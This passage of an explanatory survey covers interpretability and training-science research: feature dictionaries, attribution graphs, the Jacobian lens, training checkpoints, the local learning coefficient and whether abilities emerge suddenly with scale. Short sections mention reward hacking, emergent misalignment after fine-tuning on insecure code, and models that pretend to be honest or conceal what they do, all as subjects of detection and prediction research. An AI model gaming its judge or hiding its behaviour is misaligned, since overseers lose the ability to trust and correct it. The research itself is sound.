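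A dictionary with N live features had an even chance of including a concept that occurs slightly less than once in N tokens. To have the same chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live features, roughly 80 times as many as the largest one had. Templeton and colleagues expect that the training data would also have to grow in proportion, and the computation grows with the number of features times the amount of data. On those assumptions, training such a dictionary would take more than 6,000 times as much computation.

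The rule has two limits. First, the autoencoder's training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so the experiment can't show whether a feature is missing because Sonnet represents the concept poorly or because the concept was too rare in the autoencoder's training text. Second, a concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Even so, reading through a catalogue of features is a poor way to find a rare and dangerous property, because rare properties are the last to be included.

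Having a feature for something also doesn't show that the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a prompt about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. They switched off each active feature and measured the change in the logit for "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the steps a person would expect. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by strength of activation, and the California feature 97th.

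The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features mostly described the input or the output, perhaps because the steps in between took place in other layers.

### Graphs of a single answer

To follow a computation through all the layers, researchers need features that connect to one another. An autoencoder describes the activations at one point, but the MLPs between two points are nonlinear, so there is no simple formula for how one feature affects the next. A transcoder avoids this problem by taking an MLP's input and learning to produce the MLP's output as a sum of a few features.

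The researcher then puts transcoders in place of the MLPs and holds the attention proportions and rescaling factors at the values they had for the prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear. Along the direct route through the residual stream, feature s contributes

fₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

to feature t, where eₜ is the row of the encoder that detects t. If fₛ is 2 and the dot product is 0.3 (invented numbers), the contribution is 0.6. Collecting these contributions for one prompt and deleting the small ones leaves an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt to the predicted token.

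In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built such graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes input from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a feature that a model builds up over several layers appears once in the graph instead of many times. They developed the method on an 18-layer model and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper that covers ten kinds of behaviour. Anthropic reported solid evidence that Claude sometimes uses the same concepts across languages.

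The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The researchers judged what was satisfying without a formal threshold, but even this rough figure is useful because papers on circuits seldom report a failure rate. Because attention is held fixed, the graphs also cannot show why a head attended where it did, which was most of the explanation for induction heads and for Chinchilla's correct-letter heads.

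### Dictionaries for a whole family of models

Google DeepMind released its dictionaries for others to use. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained them for all five sizes of the open-weight model Gemma 3 (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion weights). Every layer of every model has autoencoders at three places (the attention heads' output, the MLP's output and the residual stream) and a transcoder for the MLP. Most of these dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and four layers of each model have residual stream dictionaries with a million.

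Every dictionary also has a version for the model Google trained to hold conversations. The team made each version by further training the original dictionary on conversations, which is faster than training a new one.

A dictionary can be large relative to the model it describes. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights and a residual stream of width 5,376. A dictionary of a million features for that stream needs about 11 billion weights, because each feature has an encoder row and a decoder direction of that length. Google DeepMind reported that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights. The stored data is about 85 times what it would take to store the residual stream from every layer of the 80-layer model described earlier for a billion tokens.

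Cross-layer transcoders need the most computing resources, because each feature has a separate direction for every layer it can write to. A model with 26 layers, like the 1-billion-weight Gemma, has 351 combinations of a layer to read from and a layer to write to. The largest Gemma has 62 layers and 1,953 combinations. McDougall and colleagues wrote software that skips inactive features, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers. They released cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest models. For the other three, they offer an alternative that covers four layers and needs fewer resources.

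They also tested the dictionaries, but warned that researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. Features that were active less often tended to be easier to interpret. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token improved reconstruction without noticeably harming interpretability. On the 1-billion-weight model, cross-layer transcoders produced simpler attribution graphs than single-layer ones, as Ameisen and colleagues had found.

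### The words a model is ready to say

A newer method needs no dictionary training at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several related models by asking which activations make a model more likely to produce a given word, either at once or later in the text. They measured how a small change to the residual stream h at one layer changes the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones. Averaged over a thousand prompts, these measurements form a matrix J for each layer, and

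scores = W J h

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by a Jacobian averaged over prompts, rescales the result, and applies the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The average matters because an activation may promote a word on a single prompt only due to the context.

The highest-scoring words often name an intermediate step. On a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" scored high partway through the layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes another test, in which one edit, swapping "France" for "China", changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

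About 25 of these directions were active at a time in the middle layers, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether this small share affected Claude's answers, Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's activation pattern into the part made of these directions, which held 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance, and the rest. They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped the pattern for the chosen item with the pattern for another. The other item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the small part, and in 5% when they swapped only the large part.

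Removing the ten strongest directions at each position across a wide band of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Claude still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on MMLU multiple-choice questions. It did better on maths problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

These experiments suggest that the share of variance explained is a poor test of a dictionary. A reconstruction that captures 65% of the variance could in principle leave out everything the Jacobian lens picks up. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of autoencoder features line up with the directions the lens picks up. The others are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, so a catalogue that treats all features alike will consist largely of syntax and bookkeeping features.

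The lens also misses concepts that the vocabulary can't express in a single token, and its results for the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues compare the active words to the contents of a global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory explains what people can consciously report. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and the results above don't depend on the comparison.

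### Whether larger models are easier to interpret

If large models organised their knowledge more clearly than small ones, they might be worth the resources needed to study them, even for basic research. Around 2017, Chris Olah drew a curve of interpretability against model capability that suggested something like this. On his curve, very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are hard, because they are too weak to learn the right concepts and rely on a tangle of poor substitutes. Olah called this dip the valley of confused abstractions. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clear and recognisable. Interpretability falls again in models beyond that level, as their concepts become alien to people.

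In the discussion under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about the curve, Olah asked readers not to take it too seriously and listed the informal observations behind it. A handwritten-digit classifier with no hidden layer is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. AlexNet, which is much larger and was trained on photographs, is easier to understand than the single-hidden-layer model, and InceptionV1, a later and more accurate classifier, is easier still. He thought the models' weakness was only one possible reason for this pattern. Models trained on small data sets might overfit, memorising details of their training examples, and overfitted features may be harder to interpret. The models might also differ in how much superposition they use, or the pattern might be specific to vision.

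Nanda doubted that the curve holds for language models. One-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, a pattern he called completely unlike that of image models. He guessed that the difference arises because text comes in discrete tokens, which suit clean, logical algorithms, while an image model must use much of its capacity to turn pixels into something meaningful. His modular addition network fits this guess.

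The post's author had replied that one-layer transformers might sit at the easy left end of the curve, with every current large model still in the valley. That is possible, but nobody has said how capable a language model must be to leave the valley, so the curve could fit almost any result. Olah himself thought that superposition was the main difficulty in language models and that they differ a good deal from vision models in this respect.

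*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured the later part of the curve for vision models. Participants saw images that activate a unit of a network strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine models, neither a larger model nor a larger training set made the units easier to interpret. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the last model on Olah's list, so the improvement he noticed seems to have stopped there.

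The evidence for language models is less direct. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to concentrate on one thing while copying out an unrelated sentence. The lens tended to detect the target more often in larger models, but this may reflect how well a model follows the instruction more than how easy it is to interpret. The Sonnet study suggests that individual concepts can be quite clear in a large model even as a complete list of them becomes unattainable. Similarly, a commenter on the post suggested that the number of abilities researchers can explain may rise with size while the explained share falls. On the evidence from Claude, that seems more plausible than a single curve relating interpretability to size.

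### The dispute between ambitious and pragmatic research

A falling share matters a great deal to someone who wants to rule out hidden failures, but little to someone who wants a tool for a particular job. This difference became an open dispute in 2025, starting with the sparse autoencoder.

That March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from a test of whether autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team reasoned that a detector built from a few clean features should be less likely to depend on accidents of its training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations worked almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature could not fit the training data, and one that used about 20 fitted it but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar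 prompts. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions. It did worse than a probe trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had evidently lost information the task needed. The team then lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that decision even though it offered hundreds of new autoencoders.

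This is good evidence against using dictionaries to detect something researchers can already label. It is weaker evidence against using them for discovery, since nobody can train a probe for a property nobody has thought of. The same team found autoencoders fairly helpful for noticing flaws in its data sets. But Barez and colleagues list duplicate features and features that differ between training runs among the known failures of autoencoders, and either would make a surprising dictionary entry harder to trust.

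In December 2025, Nanda and his team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress towards full reverse engineering had been disappointing. They proposed that researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a task on present models that stands in for it, and judge their work by results on that task. They also recommended trying the simplest method first and using more complicated ones only when it fails.

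Leo Gao of OpenAI replied a few days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared the pragmatic approach to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger that reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He thought understanding was most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be honest or only pretending to be. He also expected future systems to differ a lot from present ones, and argued that knowing why a safety method works gives people a better chance of foreseeing when it will fail. As evidence of progress towards full understanding, he cited smaller and more faithful circuits, including those in his team's weight-sparse transformers.

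Nanda's team and Gao disagree about what present work can show about later models, though neither was defending the sparse autoencoder as it stood. Gao had helped develop the TopK version and then moved on to training models that are sparse from the start. His methods would need to scale to models of practical size, and his own team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to be at the frontier. Nanda's team relies on its stand-in tasks resembling the problems that will matter, which is hard to check for a model that conceals what it does.

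Work on Claude since then has elements of both sides. The Jacobian lens is a simple method, little more than an average of gradients, and Gurnee and colleagues used it in safety tests. They also used it to make a claim about the model's overall organisation, the kind of claim ambitious researchers want.

### What released dictionaries change

Building a dictionary requires white-box access and computing power that few outsiders have. If Claude 3 Sonnet had the width of 8,192 used in earlier examples, its dictionary of 34 million features would have about 550 billion weights. Anthropic has never published the model's actual width or size, so Templeton and colleagues left the units off some of their graphs. Outsiders can read about the features but can't check them or look for others.

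Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) removes most of the cost of obtaining feature dictionaries for one family of models, Gemma. Anyone can use the dictionaries under a permissive licence, and the download pages include a few lines of Python that load one. A researcher then needs only enough hardware to run the Gemma model with a dictionary attached, and a single processor is enough for the smaller sizes. People without that hardware can use the demo on the website Neuronpedia, which shows features and circuits in a browser.

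A ready-made dictionary also fixes many decisions in advance. The user can't change the training text to include more of the concepts it seldom mentions, and training a better dictionary again requires a large budget. For some settings, McDougall and colleagues released several dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights, so an outsider can test at almost no cost whether a feature appears consistently or only by chance.

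A dictionary trained on Gemma's activations doesn't work on Claude's, so dictionaries for open models don't help with closed ones. Anthropic has published code for the Jacobian lens, which anyone can apply to an open-weight model without training a second network. But repeating the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 would require the model's gradients, and outsiders have access only to its inputs and outputs.

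## Training checkpoints and how abilities form

A feature dictionary describes a finished model, so researchers can't use it to find out when a feature formed or which training text produced it. Until 2023, outside researchers could rarely get both the checkpoints and the training data needed to answer these questions.

### What Pythia and Olmo released

The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia suite to fill this gap. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on a public collection of English text called the Pile. They then trained the same eight sizes on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed, for 16 models in total. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and all eight models in a set were given the same text in the same order, so differences between two of them at the same training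 step don't come from the data.

The team published 154 checkpoints of every model: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps at doubling intervals, and one every 1,000 steps after that. At 16 bits per weight, the largest model's checkpoints take up about 3.7 terabytes. Among the other public suites in their comparison, GPT-Neo had at least 30 checkpoints per model, while some BLOOM models had only 8 and some OPT models only 2.

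They also released a script that rebuilds the exact batches used in training. A researcher can look up the text a model was trained on between two checkpoints, or change that text and train again from the earlier checkpoint. To study gender bias, the team repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns made feminine, and the resulting models scored lower on a bias benchmark.

Another of their experiments compared models of different sizes across checkpoints to measure whether they do better on questions whose terms are common in the training data. Models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to show this pattern after step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training. The pattern was largely absent from the smaller models, so someone who had followed only the 1-billion-weight model through training would have had little reason to expect it.

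The original suite has one training run for each size and data set, so researchers can't use it to distinguish regular stages of learning from accidents of a single run. Van der Wal and colleagues later compared runs with different random seeds. According to Barez and colleagues, abilities generally appeared at similar stages across these runs and internal representations developed consistently, but a few runs differed substantially.

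*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used checkpoints of Olmo's 1-billion-weight model from 2 billion to 3 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as any Pythia model was trained on. Olmo's training data is also public, and OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens of it for passages that a model has reproduced word for word. These matches can reveal memorised text, but not how a model combined several sources into a new answer.

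### Syntactic attention before grammar

Checkpoints show the order of events in training, which is weak evidence of cause. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) therefore trained their own models in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* so they could change the training process. They used BERT, a 12-layer transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. If "nests" is hidden in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". To measure this syntactic attention, the team treated the heads' attention as a guess at each sentence's structure and compared it with human annotations of Wall Street Journal articles. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. A model passes a pair if it assigns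 a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so random guessing scores 0.5.

They located sudden changes with a formula. For a measure f, the break is the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. If accuracy goes from 0.50 to 0.51 and then to 0.65 over two such intervals, the value at the middle point is 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13.

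BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Grammatical ability jumped later, while the loss was still falling. All three runs showed this order. However, the runs with more syntactic attention did not have better language ability, which is a reason to doubt that one caused the other.

To test for cause, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

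new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically connected words)

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. These are the average results after 100,000 steps (GLUE is a benchmark of language understanding, on which they tested the models after fine-tuning):

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
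| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing syntactic attention eliminated the sudden rise in grammatical ability. This is much better evidence of causation than the order of events, but the effect is partial. The suppressed model still scored well above chance, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models eventually represent some of the grammar in other ways. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting text in general, so some of the loss in grammatical ability may be a side effect. Promoting syntactic attention did not improve grammatical ability.

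The result in the last row was a surprise. Models with syntactic attention suppressed learned a different strategy, which produced its own drop in loss at around 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues think the two strategies compete, and that briefly delaying syntactic attention lets the model benefit from both, although the advantage faded in longer runs. When the suppression lasted too long, syntactic attention never spiked. The models turned out worst when the researchers lifted the penalty in the middle of the other strategy's transition. Developers who want to correct a model during training may therefore do harm if they act at the wrong moment.

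### Matching features between checkpoints

Chen and colleagues tracked one structure they already knew about. A sparse autoencoder could reveal others, but autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce two unrelated lists of features. Bayazit and colleagues avoided this problem with a crosscoder, which learns a single list of features shared by several checkpoints.

A crosscoder computes one strength fᵢ for each feature from the activations of all the checkpoints together. The decoder has a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint c:

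x̂(c) = b(c) + f₁d₁(c) + f₂d₂(c) + …

Training minimises the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, both summed over checkpoints. If a feature's direction has near-zero length at an early checkpoint but is long at a later one, the model probably acquired the feature between them.

Bayazit and colleagues wanted to know which features a model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much switching off a feature would raise

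log P(wrong verb) − log P(right verb),

and divided the size of this effect by its sum over all the checkpoints. If the effects at three checkpoints were 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 (invented numbers), the shares would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three models with about a billion weights: Pythia, Olmo and the multilingual BLOOM. Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens to more than 90% after 4 billion. Some of its features had these shares:

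| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Early in training, the model seems to rely on pieces of words that happen to indicate a singular or plural subject. Later, features for whole grammatical categories matter more. Barez and colleagues report the same general order in several other studies, with surface patterns first and abstract features afterwards.

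The shares don't show the absolute size of an effect, so a feature can have a share of 0.82 and hardly matter. With only three checkpoints, they also can't show whether a feature appeared suddenly. The "man" feature is hard to reconcile with steady development, since it matters at the start and the end but not in between. Another feature may have temporarily taken over its role, or the estimate may be noisy.

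Olmo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. Benchmark scores would not have shown nearly all of that change. The final weights also may not show which abilities came and went during training. In artificial tasks that Barez and colleagues describe, in-context learning appeared and was then replaced by memorised answers while the loss was still falling.

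### Abrupt learning that the average hides

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding sudden learning that doesn't show in the average loss. POLCA splits the loss by example and by direction in the space of weights, and it doesn't require anyone to name an ability in advance.

Between two checkpoints, the weights move by some step. For an example x and a direction b of length 1, the change in loss that comes from moving along b is approximately

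(b · gradient of the loss on x) × (b · step),

plus a small correction for curvature. Suppose that movement along one direction lowers the loss on a token by 0.5 while movement along another raises it by 0.4. (The numbers are invented.) The token's loss falls by only 0.1, and its ordinary curve looks almost flat. POLCA keeps the two curves apart and then groups tokens whose curves along the same direction have similar shapes. For its directions it uses those in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints.

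The first test used a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Adding the digits in a column and carrying a 1 from the previous column are separate skills. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by column but not by whether they involved a carry, and carries made up at most 51% of the tokens in any group. In the best POLCA group, 97% of the tokens involved a carry, and the group contained about three quarters of the carries the researchers were looking for. After step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

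These figures depend on the choice of directions. With random directions, the best group still had 90% carries, but only 3% of groups had a late breakthrough. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the grouping on this task, where they knew which skills to expect.

They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they examined, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Their automatic labels covered only parts of speech, so they would miss a group defined by meaning. It is also unclear what a breakthrough along one direction means if the model's predictions for those tokens improve smoothly. The breakthrough may be a skill forming, but the English experiment doesn't show that the model uses it as a skill.

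Kangaslahti and colleagues say the main obstacles to using their method on larger models are the computation needed to find the directions and the need for frequent checkpoints. Even Pythia's checkpoints are far apart for this purpose. After the first thousand steps, a Pythia model trains on 2.1 billion tokens between checkpoints, about 18 times as many as the Wikipedia model was trained on in total.

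### The local learning coefficient

Researchers might detect a transition by measuring a model's effective complexity, without a list of skills or examples. The best-known candidate measure is the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

The local learning coefficient describes how much the weights around a trained solution can vary without raising the loss much. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient.

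For example, if a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just x², they form a strip with width 2√ε, so λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10. Both models have two weights, but the second is effectively simpler because y doesn't affect its loss. A lower λ means that the weights can change in more ways without raising the loss much.

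Nobody can measure such a volume directly for millions of weights, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near a checkpoint. They start from the checkpoint and take many small training steps, adding random noise and a pull that keeps the weights close to where they began. They average the loss over these steps, subtract the loss at the starting point, and multiply the difference by a factor that depends on the amount of data. Around a solution with many flat directions, these steps barely raise the loss, so the estimate is low.

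Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient through the training of small transformers. Their estimates changed at points that coincide with recognisable events, such as attention heads taking on specialised roles, a result that Barez and colleagues call central to developmental interpretability. George Wang, Hoogland and others computed a separate coefficient for each head of a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Heads of the same type followed similar curves, so the researchers could sort them without deciding beforehand what types to look for. They also found a previously undescribed circuit for common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens in between. The method takes a lot of compute, and researchers have applied it to individual heads only in toy models.

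This evidence is retrospective. Researchers train a model, compute the coefficient at the saved checkpoints and match its changes to events they already know about. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition before it happens. They say the same of nearly all proposed early warnings, including the syntactic attention in BERT. A real test would apply a rule fixed in advance to a run still in progress, and would count false alarms as well as successes, because a curve that bends often could appear to predict almost anything.

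### Predicting the results of fine-tuning

Predictions about fine-tuning have come closer to this standard. Fine-tuning is short, and it starts from a model whose features researchers can already examine. According to Barez and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that signals available before fine-tuning predict how well aligned the model will be afterward.

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Certain features in the activations correspond to a persona, a character that the model can adopt. Wang and colleagues (2026) report that these features predict whether a fine-tuned model will show emergent misalignment. Developers could use them as a warning sign even if their behavioural tests don't include the situations in which the model misbehaves.

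Researchers can use persona vectors to check training data before fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations, obtained from a written description of a trait such as flattery or malice. Researchers measure how strongly each training example's activations point in that direction and flag the examples likely to produce the trait. Shifts along these vectors during fine-tuning correlate strongly with changes in the model's behaviour. But someone has to name the trait first, and changing the strength of a known trait differs from acquiring an ability the model has never had.

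Some forecasts made during training use little or no information from inside the model. Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted reward hacking, where a model earns high scores from its automatic judge while people find its answers worse. Their inputs included the judge's uncertainty and the variety of the model's answers. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, their method ranked the first higher for risk 82% of the time.

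Memorisation has been harder to forecast. In 2023, Stella Biderman and others tried to predict which passages a large Pythia model would memorise. They prioritised missing as few as possible, because the finished model would leak any passage they missed, while a false alarm would waste only a low-compute trial run. Partly trained checkpoints of the large model gave better predictions than fully trained smaller models, but the researchers still judged their method insufficient.

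### The case for a science of training

In *Position* (June 2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues make a general argument from such work against what they call the "fix it in post" mentality, in which developers train a model with little idea of what will result and then patch its faults. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but did not remove the model's bias.

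Some researchers argue that an explanation of a behaviour has to include how it developed, because studying only the finished model can be misleading. Researchers once hoped that neurons which respond to a single class would make networks easy to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues later found that they are a useless remnant of early training. An explanation of the training process also applies to every model that process produces, so it is less likely to describe an accident of one set of weights.

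Biderman and colleagues propose to judge progress by what researchers can do:

1. Predict a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins.
2. Intervene when a run is heading towards a bad result.
3. Design a training procedure that reliably produces the properties they want.

Scaling laws already achieve the first of these for loss, but nobody can do it reliably for most other properties. Even success at all three would not be enough, according to the paper, because a fitted curve or a lucky recipe can work without explaining anything.

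Biderman and colleagues' main example of progress is research on memorisation. The Pythia team had expected models to memorise text from late in training more often, because fewer updates would follow to overwrite it, but their experiment found no effect of position. Later studies with better methods did find an effect, and other researchers could overturn the published result because the checkpoints and data were public. Biderman and colleagues think most mechanistic interpretability does not make this kind of progress, because researchers describe the circuits of one model and do not ask why they formed.

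They answer critics who think engineering is doing well without theory by arguing that its successes at one model size give limited guidance at the next. They also disagree that networks are too complicated for theory, pointing out that thermodynamics and genetics make useful statistical predictions about random processes. They grant that safety teams under pressure need quick fixes, and want to supplement these with better methods as they become available.

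A more practical objection is the amount of computing required. The best evidence about causes comes from changing one thing and training again. O'Brien and colleagues did this by training three models with 6.9 billion weights on differently filtered data. The models trained without text related to biological weapons did not learn about the subject, and fine-tuning could not easily give them that knowledge. At six operations per weight per token, each run of 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or nearly two years on one processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500 years on the same processor. Few organisations could afford to repeat that run to test a single cause, and a result from the smaller models might not hold for the larger one.

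Open suites also cover little of post-training. Pythia's models were trained only to predict text, whereas refusals, reward hacking and much of an assistant's character come from later stages. Olmo is better in this respect because OLMoTrace also searches its instruction-tuning data. But public checkpoints from post-training are scarce, and the fine-tuning results above suggest that these stages alter many of the properties safety researchers most want to predict.

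The remaining obstacle is access. Bayazit and colleagues could work from public checkpoints and text that matched or resembled each model's training data, but Chen and colleagues and Kangaslahti and colleagues had to control the training itself. Many open-weight releases include neither checkpoints nor training data, so outsiders can't study how those models formed. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss models resist harmful fine-tuning much better than comparable open-weight models. Other developers would like to imitate this resistance, but OpenAI has not fully disclosed the training that produced it.

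## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

To predict what a larger model will learn, researchers first have to know whether abilities arrive gradually or suddenly. They can study this without looking inside a model, by giving the same test to models of different sizes. Scaling laws describe average loss over more than seven orders of magnitude of training compute, but scores on particular tasks are much less regular.

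### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a graph of test scores against training compute, the curve for such an ability stays flat at the level of guessing, then rises steeply. Extending the flat part of the curve would not predict the rise.

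One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family with 125 million to 6.7 billion weights scored close to zero, though training compute rose about fiftyfold across that range. The next model up, with 13 billion weights and twice the compute, scored well above zero. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came only at 68 billion weights.

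This test comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks contributed by many researchers. Wei's team sorted all 210 tasks by how scores changed with size:

| Pattern | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 58 |
| Near chance, then a jump with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Near chance, then a jump with PaLM, a later Google family | 42 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
| Other, such as too few questions or no relation to size | 40 |

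Nearly a third of the tasks, 67, fit the definition. Two of the researchers classified the tasks by hand, and they acknowledge that "near chance" is partly subjective. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic tasks were emergent less often than the researchers had expected.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion weights did not, perhaps because of better training data. Developers can also misjudge why a model lacks an ability. When GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion weights without a major change to the architecture.

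### Scoring rules that create jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a right answer consists of n tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

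exact-match accuracy = pⁿ,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p). With ten tokens, a steady rise in p has these effects:

| Probability of each token being right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of errors falls by 1.5 from each row to the next, but most of the gain in accuracy comes in the last step. The formula is only an approximation because, as Schaeffer's team acknowledges, tokens in a real answer are not independent.

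A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

To check the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they scored exact matches, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored better than chance. The experiment needed only black-box access, through OpenAI's paid interface. But the two largest models had 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, so the experiment gives little evidence of how smoothly models improve within that 26-fold gap.

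They also examined the published BIG-Bench results. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei's team had labelled emergent appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. The strength of this evidence depends on how common those two rules are in BIG-Bench overall. They ran a more direct test on multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

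### Thresholds that remain under smoother measures

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this work fully ruled out emergence. One practical objection is that a person who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For such uses, a measure that counts only fully correct answers is the one that matters, even if an underlying measure improves smoothly.

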